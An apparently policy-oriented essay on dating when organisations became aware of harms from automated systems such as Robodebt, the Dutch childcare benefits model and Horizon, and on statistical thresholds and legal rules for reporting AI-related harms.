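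Anyone who tries to establish years later when an organisation became aware of a harm already knows that the harm occurred, which makes the early warnings look clearer than they were. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war and told some of them who had won. He then asked everyone how likely each outcome had been, given only the events beforehand. People who had been told an outcome rated it as more likely than those who had not, even when they tried to ignore what they knew.

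A fair test of whether an organisation was aware of the harm by a proposed date uses only what was on file on that date. The best evidence is a warning that someone wrote down at the time without knowing what would happen. A later recollection of having been worried is much weaker evidence.

Three public scandals over automated systems left enough documents to try to date when each organisation became aware of the harm. No law gave the organisations a deadline for reporting it, so the dates below are hypothetical. I have assumed a rule under which the reporting period begins when the staff responsible for a system have evidence of a reasonable possibility that it has wronged someone. Only the Dutch childcare benefits affair involved machine learning. Australia's Robodebt applied a fixed arithmetical rule, and the British Post Office's Horizon was accounting software with bugs.

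### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services used Robodebt to look for people who had received too much in benefits. The scheme took a person's pay from tax records, spread it evenly over the period the employer had reported (often a whole year), and compared the result with what the person had declared each fortnight.

Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, loses her job and lives on benefits for the second half. Spread over 26 fortnights, her pay comes to A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$1,000 of income in every fortnight on benefits. She then has to prove otherwise, perhaps with payslips from five years ago, or repay money she was entitled to.

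The dates below come from the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) and the overview by the Royal Commission that investigated the scheme, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). The Department of Social Services, named in several rows, was responsible for benefits policy.

| Date | Warning or event |
|---|---|
| 7 November 2014 | A policy official at Social Services advises that averaging does not accord with the legislation |
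| 12 December 2014 | A planning document at Human Services records that averaging increases debts by 13.06% |
| 18 December 2014 | A Social Services lawyer advises that averaged debts may not be consistent with the law |
| February 2015 | Human Services tells ministers that, according to Social Services, the scheme needs a change in the law |
| 25 March 2015 | A cabinet committee approves a proposal that does not mention averaging |
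| 2015 | Pilots raise the first debts |
| September 2016 | Full launch, with 20,000 letters a week |
| December 2016 | Journalists and the main welfare organisation describe wrong debts |
| August 2018 | Outside solicitors advise in a draft that averaging is not permissible, and nobody finalises the draft |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, reaches much the same conclusion |
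| November 2019 | The government stops raising debts from averaged income alone |

Under a rule that requires actual harm, the 2014 advice could not have established awareness, because the scheme had not yet harmed anyone. The earliest defensible date is in 2015, when the pilots raised their first debts from tax data that nobody had confirmed. By then Human Services knew of the legal objection, having passed it on to ministers. A duty like section 8(e) might have applied earlier, in December 2014, since the planning document and the two advices together reasonably supported the conclusion that the scheme would overcharge people.

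That date passes the hindsight test, though not easily. According to SBS, a former Social Services director told the Royal Commission that the legal advice was "black and white". The advice was only that averaged debts "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework". Two officials told the Anti-Corruption Commission in 2025 that they had found the proposal laughable or had wanted to swear. But a colleague's email of 12 November 2014 was milder: "As a broad concept it sounded OK", although it had problems. The later recollections make the warning sound much stronger than the documents do. Even so, the policy advice of 7 November was blunt, and harm can be a reasonable possibility even when lawyers are not unanimous.

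The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated the scheme and in April 2017 found it consistent with the law. That conclusion is poor evidence of what a well-informed person would have thought, because the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It therefore does little to show that officials could not have been expected to see the problem in 2015. The Commission also found that another senior official had intentionally misled Social Services that year, but it found no corrupt conduct by the other four people it investigated.

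The Royal Commission considered that the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality were apparent by the beginning of 2017. On 27 January, Human Services' own figures showed that 99,404 people, 76% of those the online system had dealt with, had debts based on averaging. The government eventually repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled debts of A$1.75 billion. A report after the first pilot debts would have reached a regulator before the scheme began sending thousands of letters.

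### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated many parents who claimed childcare benefit as fraudsters, and some had to repay thousands of euros. From April 2013 to July 2020, the authority used a machine-learning model to help choose whom to check. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic machines* (2021), the model scored applications by how likely they were to be inaccurate. It learned which features of an application suggested errors or fraud, and NL Times' *People with low incomes under extra scrutiny at Tax Service* (2021) reports that it gave people on low incomes higher risk scores. A separate team investigated organised fraud without relying on the model, and the decision to reclaim a family's entire benefit was based on law and policy.

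The affair therefore involved at least two harms, with different dates of awareness. For the parents in one of the fraud team's largest cases, the best date is March 2017. According to a debate in the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, a legal specialist at the tax authority wrote a memo that month advising it to compensate them, but the authority did not follow the advice. The specialist wrote the memo long before the scandal broke, so it passes the hindsight test. The memo reached parliament only in November 2020, and the government later commissioned *Reconstructie en tijdlijn van het ‘memo-Palmen’* (2021) from the consultancy PwC to trace who had received it.

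An earlier date is harder to defend for the harsh repayment demands in general. For years, the country's highest administrative court had accepted that parents who failed to pay a small part of the childcare costs themselves could lose the whole benefit. An official in 2015 could have thought the rule cruel and still believed that the law required it. In *Toespraak Chris van Dam bij de presentatie van het verslag*, van Dam (2020), who chaired the parliamentary inquiry, nevertheless concluded that since the benefit began, ministers and senior officials had had several opportunities to prevent, reduce or repair the damage. That is a fair political criticism, but it does not show when they knew of a breach.

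July 2017 is the best date for when the tax authority became aware of discrimination by its model. That April, the data-protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, had received a tip that the tax authority was recording parents' second nationalities and checking non-Dutch parents more often. When asked about this, the tax authority replied in July that it held no data on the second nationalities of Dutch applicants and did not use nationality to select people for extra checks. In April 2019, the director of its benefits department admitted that this reply had been partly incorrect or incomplete. The regulator's *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* gives this chronology and concludes that the model's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. Its *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021) imposed fines totalling €2.75 million.

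Hindsight matters little here, because the regulator had asked a factual question that the tax authority could have answered by reading the model's list of inputs. The income scores are a harder case, because a model that learns its own warning signs can start flagging poor people as suspicious without anyone deciding that it should. There may then be no memo whose date shows when the organisation knew.

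People outside the tax authority could see part of the pattern. A daycare centre in Almere noticed that half its parents had lost the benefit and that almost all of them had foreign backgrounds, according to DutchNews.nl (2019). The centre could see this because it dealt with many families, each of which knew only about its own case. A reporting rule could treat a complaint from someone who sees many cases as a reason to investigate at once.

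### Horizon

The Post Office began installing Fujitsu's Horizon software in its branches in about September 1999. Bugs in the software sometimes showed shortfalls that did not exist. The Post Office made the postmasters who ran the branches repay these apparent shortfalls and prosecuted many of them. Courts wrongly convicted many hundreds of people, and about 10,000 people were eligible for compensation by mid-2025, according to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025).

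Some Fujitsu employees knew before Horizon was installed that it could produce false losses. Postmasters began to complain almost as soon as they had it. The Inquiry's chair, Sir Wyn Williams, is satisfied that a number of Post Office employees, some of them senior, knew or at the very least should have known that the first version, in use until 2010, could make such errors. His finding does not give a date for when they knew or should have known. Williams has left the supporting evidence for a later volume, which was unlikely to appear before September 2026, according to Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* (2026).

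If Fujitsu's knowledge counts as the Post Office's, the Post Office probably became aware in 2000. At the time, it was prosecuting people based on Horizon's figures, while some staff at Fujitsu, its supplier, knew the figures could be wrong. Whether a supplier's knowledge should count is a question of attribution, as it was for Twitter.

If Fujitsu's knowledge is not counted, 2000 looks too early to say the Post Office was aware of the harm. Thousands of branches were using a new accounting system, some shortfalls were real, and postmasters who had stolen money would also have blamed the computer. A few complaints in the first months would not have shown whether the system was faulty.

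Early 2002 is easier to defend. Horizon took more than two years to install, so the Post Office could have compared how often unexplained shortfalls occurred in branches that had it and branches that did not yet. If shortfalls had risen wherever Horizon was installed, a sudden rise in theft would have been an unlikely explanation. The comparison required no knowledge of bugs or later evidence. A careful organisation that kept receiving complaints would have made this comparison before taking people to court.

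The Post Office's lawyers told the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2024) that the organisation had come to assume that Horizon had no bugs and that any problems came from user error or dishonesty. Under that assumption, more complaints meant more careless or dishonest postmasters. The Post Office kept resisting the complaints until the High Court largely accepted the postmasters' case in 2019, seventeen years after the comparison would have been possible.

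### The discovery rule and the 25-year limit

Limitation law, which sets the time people have to sue, has dealt with harms that appear late for longer than reporting law has. In *Cartledge v Jopling* (1963), dust had scarred the lungs of English steelworkers years before they could have known. The House of Lords ruled that the time limit started when the damage occurred, so the men had lost their right to sue before they knew they were ill. Parliament changed the law the same year.

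Under a *discovery rule*, the period starts when the injured person knows, or reasonably should know, of the injury and its cause. In *United States v. Kubrick* (1979), a veteran lost some of his hearing after a hospital treated his infected leg with an antibiotic. He learned the probable cause in January 1969, but a doctor did not tell him until 1971 that the hospital should not have used the drug. The US Supreme Court held that the two-year period for his claim had started in 1969, because he then knew about the harm and its cause, even if he did not know that anyone was at fault.

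Reporting duties could use the same distinction. An organisation that knows its system harmed people should not be able to delay reporting the harm until it accepts that it broke the law. The Australian government conceded in 2019 that income averaging could not by itself prove a debt, but people had been showing it incorrect debts since 2016.

The discovery rule can benefit a company that may have caused harm, because discovering the harm late lets it report late, whereas a patient gains nothing from not knowing why he went deaf. Regulators cannot always rely on the rule. In *Gabelli v. SEC* (2013), the US Supreme Court held that the five-year limit on civil penalties for fraud runs from the fraud, even if the regulator discovers it later. The same limit worried EPA in the DuPont case, so EPA argued that DuPont had broken the law again each day it failed to report. AI reporting laws could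 remove doubt about whether a violation continues by stating that it lasts, along with the duty to report, until the organisation reports.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive combines a discovery rule with a final cut-off. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI systems, as a product. People have three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was responsible. Their right to sue normally expires ten years after the product reached the market, or after 25 years if a personal injury was slow to appear and they could not sue in time. A substantial modification, which can include a software update, starts a new expiry period for the modified product.

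A patient whose cancer appeared fifteen years after a faulty radiotherapy plan could therefore still sue. Victims of a scheme like Robodebt could not use the directive, because it does not cover purely financial losses. It also does not cover discrimination by itself, so a rejected job applicant would have to rely on other laws, which have their own time limits.

### What a look-back duty would need

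A look-back duty would require a provider that learns of a harm to search for earlier cases. EPA tried something similar in 1991 by inviting chemical companies to audit their files for data they should have reported, and to settle past violations. Several companies paid $1 million each. But EPA spread the terms of the offer over five years of notices, letters and amendments, and DuPont later claimed that those terms excused it from reporting environmental contamination. The judge had "great difficulty making sense" of one document, and EPA accepted that it might recover nothing for the drinking-water data. An AI regulator that offers leniency for old cases should state in one document which cases it covers and when the offer ends.

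The provider also needs to have kept its logs. The AI Act will require providers and deployers of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months, and providers to keep technical documentation for ten years. Someone whose injury is slow to appear may have 25 years to sue. A provider that deletes its logs after six months could still explain how its system was designed, but not what the system did to a particular patient.

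Keeping everything for 25 years would put privacy at serious risk, especially in chatbot conversations. A provider could keep a random tenth of its records instead. It could then estimate how many people a fault had affected, but could identify only about a tenth of them. This may be a reasonable compromise for a chatbot. For decisions about jobs, benefits or medical treatment, the provider or deployer should keep the inputs, the output and the version used for every person, because anyone harmed may be owed a remedy.

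Those records would be far more useful if organisations also archived old versions of their models. In the hiring example, the model rejected 118 more older applicants than it should have, and nobody could say which ones. If the company had kept the applications and the old model, it could find the fault, correct it and run all 3,000 older applicants through both versions. The people whom only the old version rejected would be the likely victims, though the employer might have turned some of them down anyway.

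Rerunning past cases works less well for chatbots than for Robodebt, where anyone with the payslips could redo the calculation by hand. A chatbot's replies vary at random, so the provider would have to run each conversation many times. It would also need the instructions its customers had written for the model. Even then, it could not learn how the person would have responded to a different reply.

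Finally, a look-back duty needs a rule for reopening closed complaints. The Post Office rejected complaints on the assumption that Horizon had no bugs. Once such an assumption proves false, the organisation should reopen every complaint it rejected for that reason, without waiting for each person to complain again. The rule could apply when the provider confirms a fault, when research changes how old data is interpreted, or when a court or tribunal rejects a decision on grounds that apply to other people too.

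Robodebt shows why tribunal decisions should be on that list. Tribunal members repeatedly ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. Human Services corrected the individual cases, did not appeal, and kept using averaging for everyone else. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), the Royal Commission recommended that officials flag significant tribunal decisions to senior staff, and that departments finalise draft legal advice within three months or record why they have not. The second recommendation would have required Human Services to finalise the solicitors' draft, or record why it had not, by November 2018, ten months before the Solicitor-General's advice.

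Searching years of records takes longer than the 15 days allowed for a new incident. A provider could report the pattern within 15 days and the number of past cases within, say, six months. It should also write to affected people who never complained. The Royal Commission had no doubt that some Australians had paid debts they did not owe because they could not disprove them, and a search limited to complaints would miss these people.

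## How to set a detection threshold

A detection threshold is a rule for how much evidence a company needs before it starts an investigation or makes a report. The company needs one whether it searches old records or watches new ones arrive. With a lower threshold, it gets more false alarms but misses fewer real harms. Waiting for more data reduces both kinds of error, but the system may go on hurting people in the meantime. Whoever sets the threshold has to decide how many false alarms, how many missed harms and how much delay to accept.

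### One harm, several dates of awareness

Take again the system with 10 million users, who would have 1,000 cases of a serious illness a year without it and have 1,200 with it. The company starts counting on 1 January. It expects about 83 cases a month and sees 100 in an average month. Counts like these vary by luck, typically by about the square root of the expected number, which statisticians call the standard deviation. The square root of 83 is about 9, so an excess of 17 cases is 1.8 standard deviations:

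excess in standard deviations = (observed − expected) / √expected

| End of | Expected cases | Observed cases | Excess in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 83 | 100 | 1.8 |
| February | 167 | 200 | 2.6 |
| March | 250 | 300 | 3.2 |
| June | 500 | 600 | 4.5 |
| August | 667 | 800 | 5.2 |

If the law treats the company as aware once the excess passes 2 standard deviations, the date of awareness is the end of February. For the same pattern of harm, a threshold of 3 moves the date to the end of March, and a threshold of 5, which physicists require before they announce a new particle, moves it to the end of August. The system causes about 100 more cases between the end of February and the end of August.

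The table assumes that every month is average. In a real year, luck could push the count above or below these figures, so the company could also miss the harm. If it tests only once, its chances of error are roughly these:

| Threshold | False alarm if the system is harmless | Harm missed after 1 month | After 3 months | After 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | 2.5% | 57% | 14% | 1% |
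| 3 standard deviations | 0.2% | 85% | 45% | 9% |

The number of users matters as much as the threshold. A company with 100,000 users and the same relative risk would see 12 cases a year instead of 10, and the excess would take more than 22 years to reach 3 standard deviations. If all providers used the same threshold, small ones would detect almost nothing unless somebody pooled their data.

### Errors in the baseline and in the count

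The 1,000 expected cases are an estimate. If the true baseline is 1,100, the excess at the end of March is only about 1.5 standard deviations and would not reach 3 until almost the end of the year. Setting the estimate too low also causes false alarms. If a harmless system's users have 1,050 cases a year and the company expects 1,000, the excess will pass 3 standard deviations in under four years and keep growing.

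Vaccine researchers ran into this problem when they built the Vaccine Safety Datalink, which monitors vaccines through the records of US health plans. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* describes how they tested their method on two vaccines against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Earlier studies had led them to expect more seizures after the older vaccine, but the data seemed to show fewer. The recorded seizure rate had changed a lot over time, most likely because the health plans had become better at collecting data. An AI provider that improves its detector for signs of distress would create the same kind of trend.

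An organisation can check a baseline by counting something that its product can't plausibly cause, known as a negative control. A chatbot provider with access to health records could count its users' broken toes. If those also rose by 20%, the baseline would probably be wrong.

Under-reporting delays detection even when the baseline is right. If the company hears of only 6% of cases, the median share for drug side effects, it expects 5 reports a month and receives 6. It then takes about 45 months to reach 3 standard deviations, by which time the system has caused about 750 extra cases. This calculation also assumes a constant reporting rate. If users of a harmless system began reporting 7.2% of cases instead of 6%, perhaps after a television programme, the company would also receive 6 reports a month.

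### When nobody has reported any harm

A company that has seen no cases of a harm can still estimate an upper limit on how common it is. If each user independently has a probability p of suffering the harm, the probability that none of n users suffers it is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when n × p is about 3. Statisticians therefore use the *rule of three*: if none of n people has suffered the harm, we can be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than about 3/n.

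For example, a company might test a medication-advice chatbot on 10,000 people, none of whom takes an overdose on its advice. The true overdose rate could still be 1 in 3,333. If the company released the chatbot to 10 million people, 3,000 of them might take an overdose. To rule out a rate above one in a million, it would have to follow 3 million people without seeing a case.

The rule assumes that the company learns of every case. If it learns of only 6%, receiving no reports of overdoses among 10,000 people is compatible with a rate of 1 in 200, which would mean 50,000 overdoses among 10 million users. A trial with a few thousand users and no reported overdoses is therefore weak evidence of safety, especially if the company relied on complaints.

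### Why testing every month causes false alarms

A company that checks its figures every month has twelve chances a year of a false alarm. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, calculated how the risk rises when researchers repeatedly test a growing set of data at the usual 5% level. With two tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 8%. It is 14% with five tests, 25% with twenty and 37% with a hundred, and it approaches 100% if testing never stops.

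*Sequential tests* solve this problem by setting a stricter limit that allows for all the planned looks at the data. The mathematician Abraham Wald published the classic version in 1945, and manufacturers used it for quality control during the Second World War, according to *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis*. Wald's test compares two possibilities, that the product is harmless and that its relative risk has some particular value r. For counts of cases, *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* describes a running score that works out as

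score = observed × ln(r) − (r − 1) × expected

The tester chooses the rates of false alarms and missed harms in advance. If these are 5% and 10%, the upper limit is about 2.9 and the lower limit about −2.3. If the score passes the upper limit, the tester raises an alarm. If it falls below the lower limit, the tester concludes that the risk has not risen to r. While the score is between the limits, the tester waits for more data. In the example, with r set to 1.2, the score rises by about 1.6 a month and passes the upper limit by the end of February.

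Matheny, Normand and colleagues (2011) used a version of Wald's test in *Evaluation of an automated safety surveillance system* to look for hospitals with too many deaths. They chose the same two error rates and set the test to detect a doubling of the odds of death. Their system raised six alerts, compared with five in the state's own reports.

The weakness of Wald's test is that somebody has to choose r. If the company in the example tested for a doubling of the risk, its score would be about −14 by the end of January. The company would correctly conclude that the risk had not doubled, and would stop looking even though the system was causing 200 extra cases a year.

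Vaccine monitors therefore use a *maximised* test, which replaces r with whatever relative risk fits the data best at each look. Kulldorff and Silva (2015), in *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal*, give the score as

score = expected − observed + observed × ln(observed / expected)

The score counts only when there are more cases than expected. For a company that plans to monitor until the expected number of cases reaches 1,000, which takes a year here, the limit is 4.32. The score is 1.6 at the end of January, 3.1 at the end of February and 4.7 at the end of March. It crosses the limit after about 2.8 months, when cases are roughly 3 standard deviations above the expected number. Even if the company checked its figures every day of the year, its total chance of a false alarm would still be 5%.

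Kulldorff and Silva also calculated how likely the test is to find harms of different sizes. Their figures apply directly to the chest-pain tool, for which 40 heart attacks per 10,000 patients would be normal and the relative risk is 1.5:

| Patients monitored | Expected heart attacks | Chance of detecting the harm |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 20 | 45% |
| 12,500 | 50 | 80% |
| 25,000 | 100 | 98% |

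The ordinary version of the test can raise an alarm after a single case if it comes early enough. If the company promises not to raise an alarm before it has seen at least six cases, it can use a slightly lower limit for the rest of the period. With 12,500 patients, this raises the chance of detection from 80% to 85% and slightly shortens the average wait. The company still has to count from the first patient.

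Checking for harm less often has no advantage. In *Continuous versus group sequential analysis*, Silva and Kulldorff advise safety monitors to obtain data as often as they can and to test whenever new data arrive.

### What sequential tests leave uncorrected

The maximised test might have revealed a risk of COVID-19 vaccination in Korea earlier. *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea* (Jeong, Cho and colleagues, 2026) applied the test month by month to past records of more than 43 million vaccinated people. The test gave a signal for myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, on 30 September 2021. The signal came from 11 cases among people aged 18 to 39 after their first dose of an mRNA vaccine, about seven times the expected number. The Korean authorities recognised the link on 14 March 2022, five and a half months later. The test gave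 no signal for a bowel condition used as a negative control.

The real advantage would probably have been smaller. Insurance claims in Korea can take three months to become available, and sometimes more than six, although the team tried to allow for late claims. Doctors had also heard about myocarditis cases abroad and may have diagnosed it more readily. The team corrected for testing the data repeatedly, but not for testing many combinations of age group, vaccine type and dose.

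Sequential tests assume that old data stay the same, as *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* points out. If an AI provider runs a new detector over last year's conversations, last year's counts will change, and the provider's detection threshold may no longer give the intended false-alarm rate.

Harm may also begin halfway through the year. If an update on 1 July made the company's system harmful, the six normal months before it would dilute the later excess, and the maximised test would not raise an alarm until mid-December. *Debate*, an article about monitoring surgeons, describes a running score that never falls below zero, so a long run of good results can't hide a later deterioration. Restarting the count after every update would also avoid the dilution, but it would let a company avoid an alarm by updating its model every month, because the score would start each month at zero,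 reach 1.6 and never come near 4.32.

### A test that uses only complaints

Most AI providers have no count of illnesses to put into these formulas, but they receive complaints. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for such data that checks whether a particular group sends more than its share of the reports.

The tester first needs to know each group's share of the affected population. In the hiring example, 500 of the 5,500 monthly applicants are 50 or older, which is 9.1%. The tester then chooses a factor, β. With β = 2, the test looks for evidence that older applicants send more than 18.2% of complaints, which is twice their share of applicants.

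That would not yet show that the model harms older applicants more often, because they may simply be more willing to complain. Dai and colleagues therefore need an assumption about reporting. If a group sends at most b times as many reports per harmed person as the population on average, then

relative risk ≥ β / b

Relative risk here compares the group with everyone affected by the system, not with people who never encountered it. If β is 1.75 and b is 1.25, the group suffers harm at least 1.4 times as often as average. But if older applicants are twice as likely as average to complain when harmed (b = 2), a result at β = 2 doesn't show that they are harmed more often. The tester can't work out b from the reports alone, so has to estimate it from other evidence or guess.

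Testing many groups, like testing every month, raises the chance of a false alarm. Dai and colleagues use the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the acceptable chance of a false alarm by the number of groups. A tester who accepts a 5% chance overall and checks ten groups allows a 0.5% chance for each group.

Their preferred test works like a series of bets. The tester starts with one imaginary euro and, before each complaint arrives, bets that it will come from an older applicant. The odds are fair if older applicants send exactly 18.2% of complaints. With a moderate stake, a complaint from an older applicant multiplies the money by 1.41, and any other complaint multiplies it by 0.91. If older applicants send 18.2% of complaints or fewer, the tester can't expect to make a profit, and the chance of *ever* reaching 20 euros is at most 1 in 20. Reaching 20 euros is therefore good evidence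 that they send more. The tester can check after every complaint without further correction.

If older applicants actually send 40% of the complaints, the money reaches 20 euros after about 37 complaints. A tester who checks ten groups has to reach 200 euros, which takes about 66 complaints, less than twice as many. In the full version of the test, the stake changes as complaints arrive and grows when the bets are succeeding.

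### The myocarditis replay

Dai and colleagues tried their method on US reports of myocarditis after COVID-19 vaccination, in the order in which they had arrived. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex and accepted a 10% chance of a false alarm. They also ran two simpler tests, which compare each group's number of reports with a limit. One of these is only approximate and can misfire early, so they made it wait for at least 25 reports. With β = 2, the alarms in 2021 would have come at these points:

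| Test | Men aged 18–29 | Boys aged 12–17 |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate limit | 34 reports, 22 February | 256 reports, 10 May |
| Betting | 61 reports, 23 March | 241 reports, 8 May |
| Exact limit | 69 reports, 28 March | 530 reports, 30 May |

The boys' alarms came later because regulators did not authorise a vaccine for 12-to-15-year-olds until May.

The Vaccine Safety Datalink monitored 23 serious conditions every week among about 10 million health plan members from December 2020 to 26 June 2021 (Klein and colleagues, *Surveillance for Adverse Events After COVID-19 mRNA Vaccination*, 2021). No condition met the preset requirement for a signal. A likely reason is that averaging over all ages can make a risk concentrated in young men hard to detect. Later studies of the same system did find myocarditis in younger adults.

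In the replay, Dai and colleagues already knew which condition to watch, which nobody knew at the start of 2021. They suggest that the first published cases might have alerted a real administrator. Without those cases, the administrator might have had to watch a thousand conditions in all 29 groups. The logic of the betting test implies that this would slightly more than double the number of reports needed, which is tolerable. A condition that wasn't on the list would be harder to deal with, and an AI provider can't easily list every way a chatbot might hurt someone.

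Another weakness is that the test compares each group's share of the reports with its share of vaccinated people, although some groups get myocarditis more often even without vaccination. According to Jeong and colleagues, Korean 12-to-17-year-olds had 2.4 to 2.9 times the average rate of myocarditis before the pandemic. If American teenagers are similar, coincidental cases after vaccination could have set off the alarm for them at β = 2 even if the vaccine were harmless. The result for men aged 18 to 29 is probably more reliable, since Korean adults under 40 had less myocarditis than average, though those figures combine men and women. A better test would compare each group's share of the reports with its normal share of myocarditis cases.

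### The mortgage test

The second trial used 2019 data on about 183,000 people to whom three large US lenders had refused a mortgage. Dai and colleagues counted a refusal as a harm if the applicant had a healthy level of debt relative to income. They looked for harmed groups among 115 combinations of race, sex and age. No real complaints existed, so they simulated three patterns: people with healthy finances complained most, everyone complained, or people with poor finances complained most.

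| β | Average number of complaints before the betting test's alarm | True relative risk of the first group it identified |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 403 to 638 | 1.65 to 1.70 |
| 1.4 | 718 to 1,542 | 1.68 to 1.77 |
| 1.6 | 1,688 to 4,157 | 1.71 to 1.82 |
| 1.8 | 4,629 to about 16,400 | 1.76 to 1.98 |

Across the three patterns of complaint, raising β from 1.2 to 1.8 required 11 to 26 times as many complaints, but the groups identified were only slightly worse off. Dai and colleagues therefore recommend starting with a small β and raising it later, which their method allows without extra false alarms. This approach is sensible for deciding what to investigate, but it is weaker for accusing a lender of discrimination, because β = 1.2 demonstrates a relative risk of 1.2 only if every group is equally ready to complain.

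In this trial too, faster detection could mean identifying a group with little extra risk. The approximate test usually needed far fewer complaints than the betting test, but when people with poor finances complained most and β was 1.6, the first group it identified had an average relative risk of only 1.05.

These tests can find only harms that affect some groups more than others. If a chatbot flattered all its users equally, each group would complain in proportion to its size, and the tests would raise no alarm. A provider would need to count complaints over time to detect that kind of harm.

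### Separate thresholds for investigating and notifying

A provider could set two thresholds, investigating at 2 standard deviations and notifying the regulator at 3, because it can investigate a false alarm quietly but may lose customers if it notifies a regulator. Suppose it monitors 1,000 possible harms like the one in the example, ten of which are real, and tests each once after three months. With a threshold of 2, it would get about 33 alarms, roughly a quarter of them correct, and would find eight or nine of the real harms. With a threshold of 3, it would get about seven alarms, roughly three-quarters of them correct, but would miss four or five of the real harms.

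Vaccine monitoring already separates detecting a signal from establishing its cause. *Safety of Ancestral Monovalent BNT162b2, mRNA-1273, and NVX-CoV2373 COVID-19 Vaccines*, a study in children, describes its statistical signals as the result of a rapid screening method with limited control for other explanations.

A company whose figures fall between the two thresholds could delay notification by investigating for a year. A regulator could prevent this by requiring notification if the company has not explained the rise within, say, 60 days of starting its investigation. In the example, the investigation would start at the end of February. The company would have to notify at the end of March if the excess had passed 3 by then, or otherwise at the end of April if it still had not explained the rise.

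The thresholds should also be lower for graver harms. If an unnecessary investigation costs C, and investigating a real harm now instead of later avoids a loss of L, then it is worth investigating when the probability that the harm is real exceeds

C / (C + L)

Suppose an investigation costs €50,000 and would end the harm a month sooner. The system in the example causes about 17 extra cases a month. If each case costs the patient and society €30,000, a month's delay costs about €500,000, and the company should investigate once the probability passes 9%. If each case were an overcharge of €300 instead, the delay would cost about €5,000, and the probability would have to reach 91%. Putting a price on illness is contentious, but a higher price would only lower the threshold.

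This calculation uses the total harm, which matters when harm is spread across many people. The energy supplier's chatbot costs customers a total of €500,000 a month, so by this reasoning it should have the same 9% threshold as the illness. A rule that lowered thresholds only for grave harms to individuals would not cover such losses.

A notification threshold should specify the size of the rise as well as the strength of the evidence. If a system would normally produce a million trivial errors a year, a rise of 1% is 10 standard deviations, which is overwhelming evidence of a rise that may not matter. Jeong and colleagues dealt with this by testing whether the relative risk exceeded a margin that depended on how severe and how common the condition was. Using a margin delays detection. If the company in the example had to show that its relative risk exceeded 1.1, it would need almost twelve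 months to reach 3 standard deviations, instead of less than three months.

### Counting small incidents as one

EU cybersecurity law has a simpler way to deal with harms that are too small to report one by one. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024) applies to cloud providers, online marketplaces, search engines and social networks, among others. Under its Article 3, in the text on Advisera's *Commission Implementing Regulation that supports NIS 2 directive*, an incident is significant if, for example, it costs the company more than €500,000 or 5% of its yearly turnover, whichever is lower. Springlex's *Article 4 Recurring incidents* (2024) gives the rule for smaller ones. They count together as one significant incident if:

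- they have occurred at least twice within six months;
- they have the same apparent root cause;
- together they meet the financial criterion in Article 3.

If a faulty update causes three outages between January and May, and each costs a large cloud provider €200,000, the outages together count as one significant incident. Springflod's *Article 3 Recurring ICT-related incidents* (2025) reproduces a similar rule from EU financial law for banks' computer failures. That rule requires firms to report the details of such incidents in aggregated form.

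The word "apparent" is useful because it makes it harder for a company to count incidents separately by leaving their cause unconfirmed. For AI, the apparent root cause could be a model version or a recurring type of error. If a benefits agency's model misread the same kind of payslip in forty cases, the agency would add up the forty losses, even if each was only a few hundred euros.

The rule would need three changes to work well for AI. First, it should count the losses of the people affected. It currently counts only the company's own losses, so it would leave out the €6 million that the energy customers lose. Second, the six-month period may be too short. A fault that costs €80,000 a month would never reach €500,000 within six months, although it would cost almost €1 million a year. Third, the rule adds up only incidents that somebody has already recognised. It wouldn't work for the 60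 heart attacks among the chest-pain patients, because nobody can tell which 20 to add up, so the law needs a threshold for rates in such cases.

### Who should choose the number?

Providers know their systems best, since they have the logs, know which errors are common, and can choose a baseline for each customer. They also benefit from a high threshold, since it means fewer reports. The European Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 already gives them some control over the threshold. It treats a system as malfunctioning if it falls short of the performance stated in the provider's technical documentation. A system with 88% accuracy is therefore malfunctioning if its provider stated 90%, but not if it stated 85%. The draft also doesn't specify how large a drop in accuracy counts as significant. The trend-reporting rule for medical devices gives manufacturers similar freedom over expected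 rates.

A regulator can set one threshold for everyone, as the Commission did with the €500,000. Companies then know what they have to report, and none can gain an advantage by choosing a lenient one. But a regulator has less data than the providers, and a number that suits credit scoring may be useless for emergency calls. Public consultation can correct some mistakes. When the EU's financial supervisors drafted rules on the content and timing of incident reports, they consulted for three months and received 109 responses, according to the Council of the EU.

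Standards bodies such as ISO have technical experts and can update a method without new legislation. However, companies employ many of those experts, and standards can take years. Late standards were one reason the EU postponed its high-risk AI rules. The cybersecurity regulation divides the work sensibly. Its technical requirements draw on existing international standards, according to a recital on Europalov, while the Commission itself decided which incidents are significant.

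AI law could follow that division. A public authority should set the error rates and the smallest reportable rise for each type of harm, because deciding how many false alarms to accept for each missed harm means deciding whose interests matter more. A standards body could specify the tests, including how to carry counts over from one model version to the next. Providers could propose their own baselines but should have to file them before monitoring starts. The regulator could then compare the baselines of similar systems and question any that looked too high.

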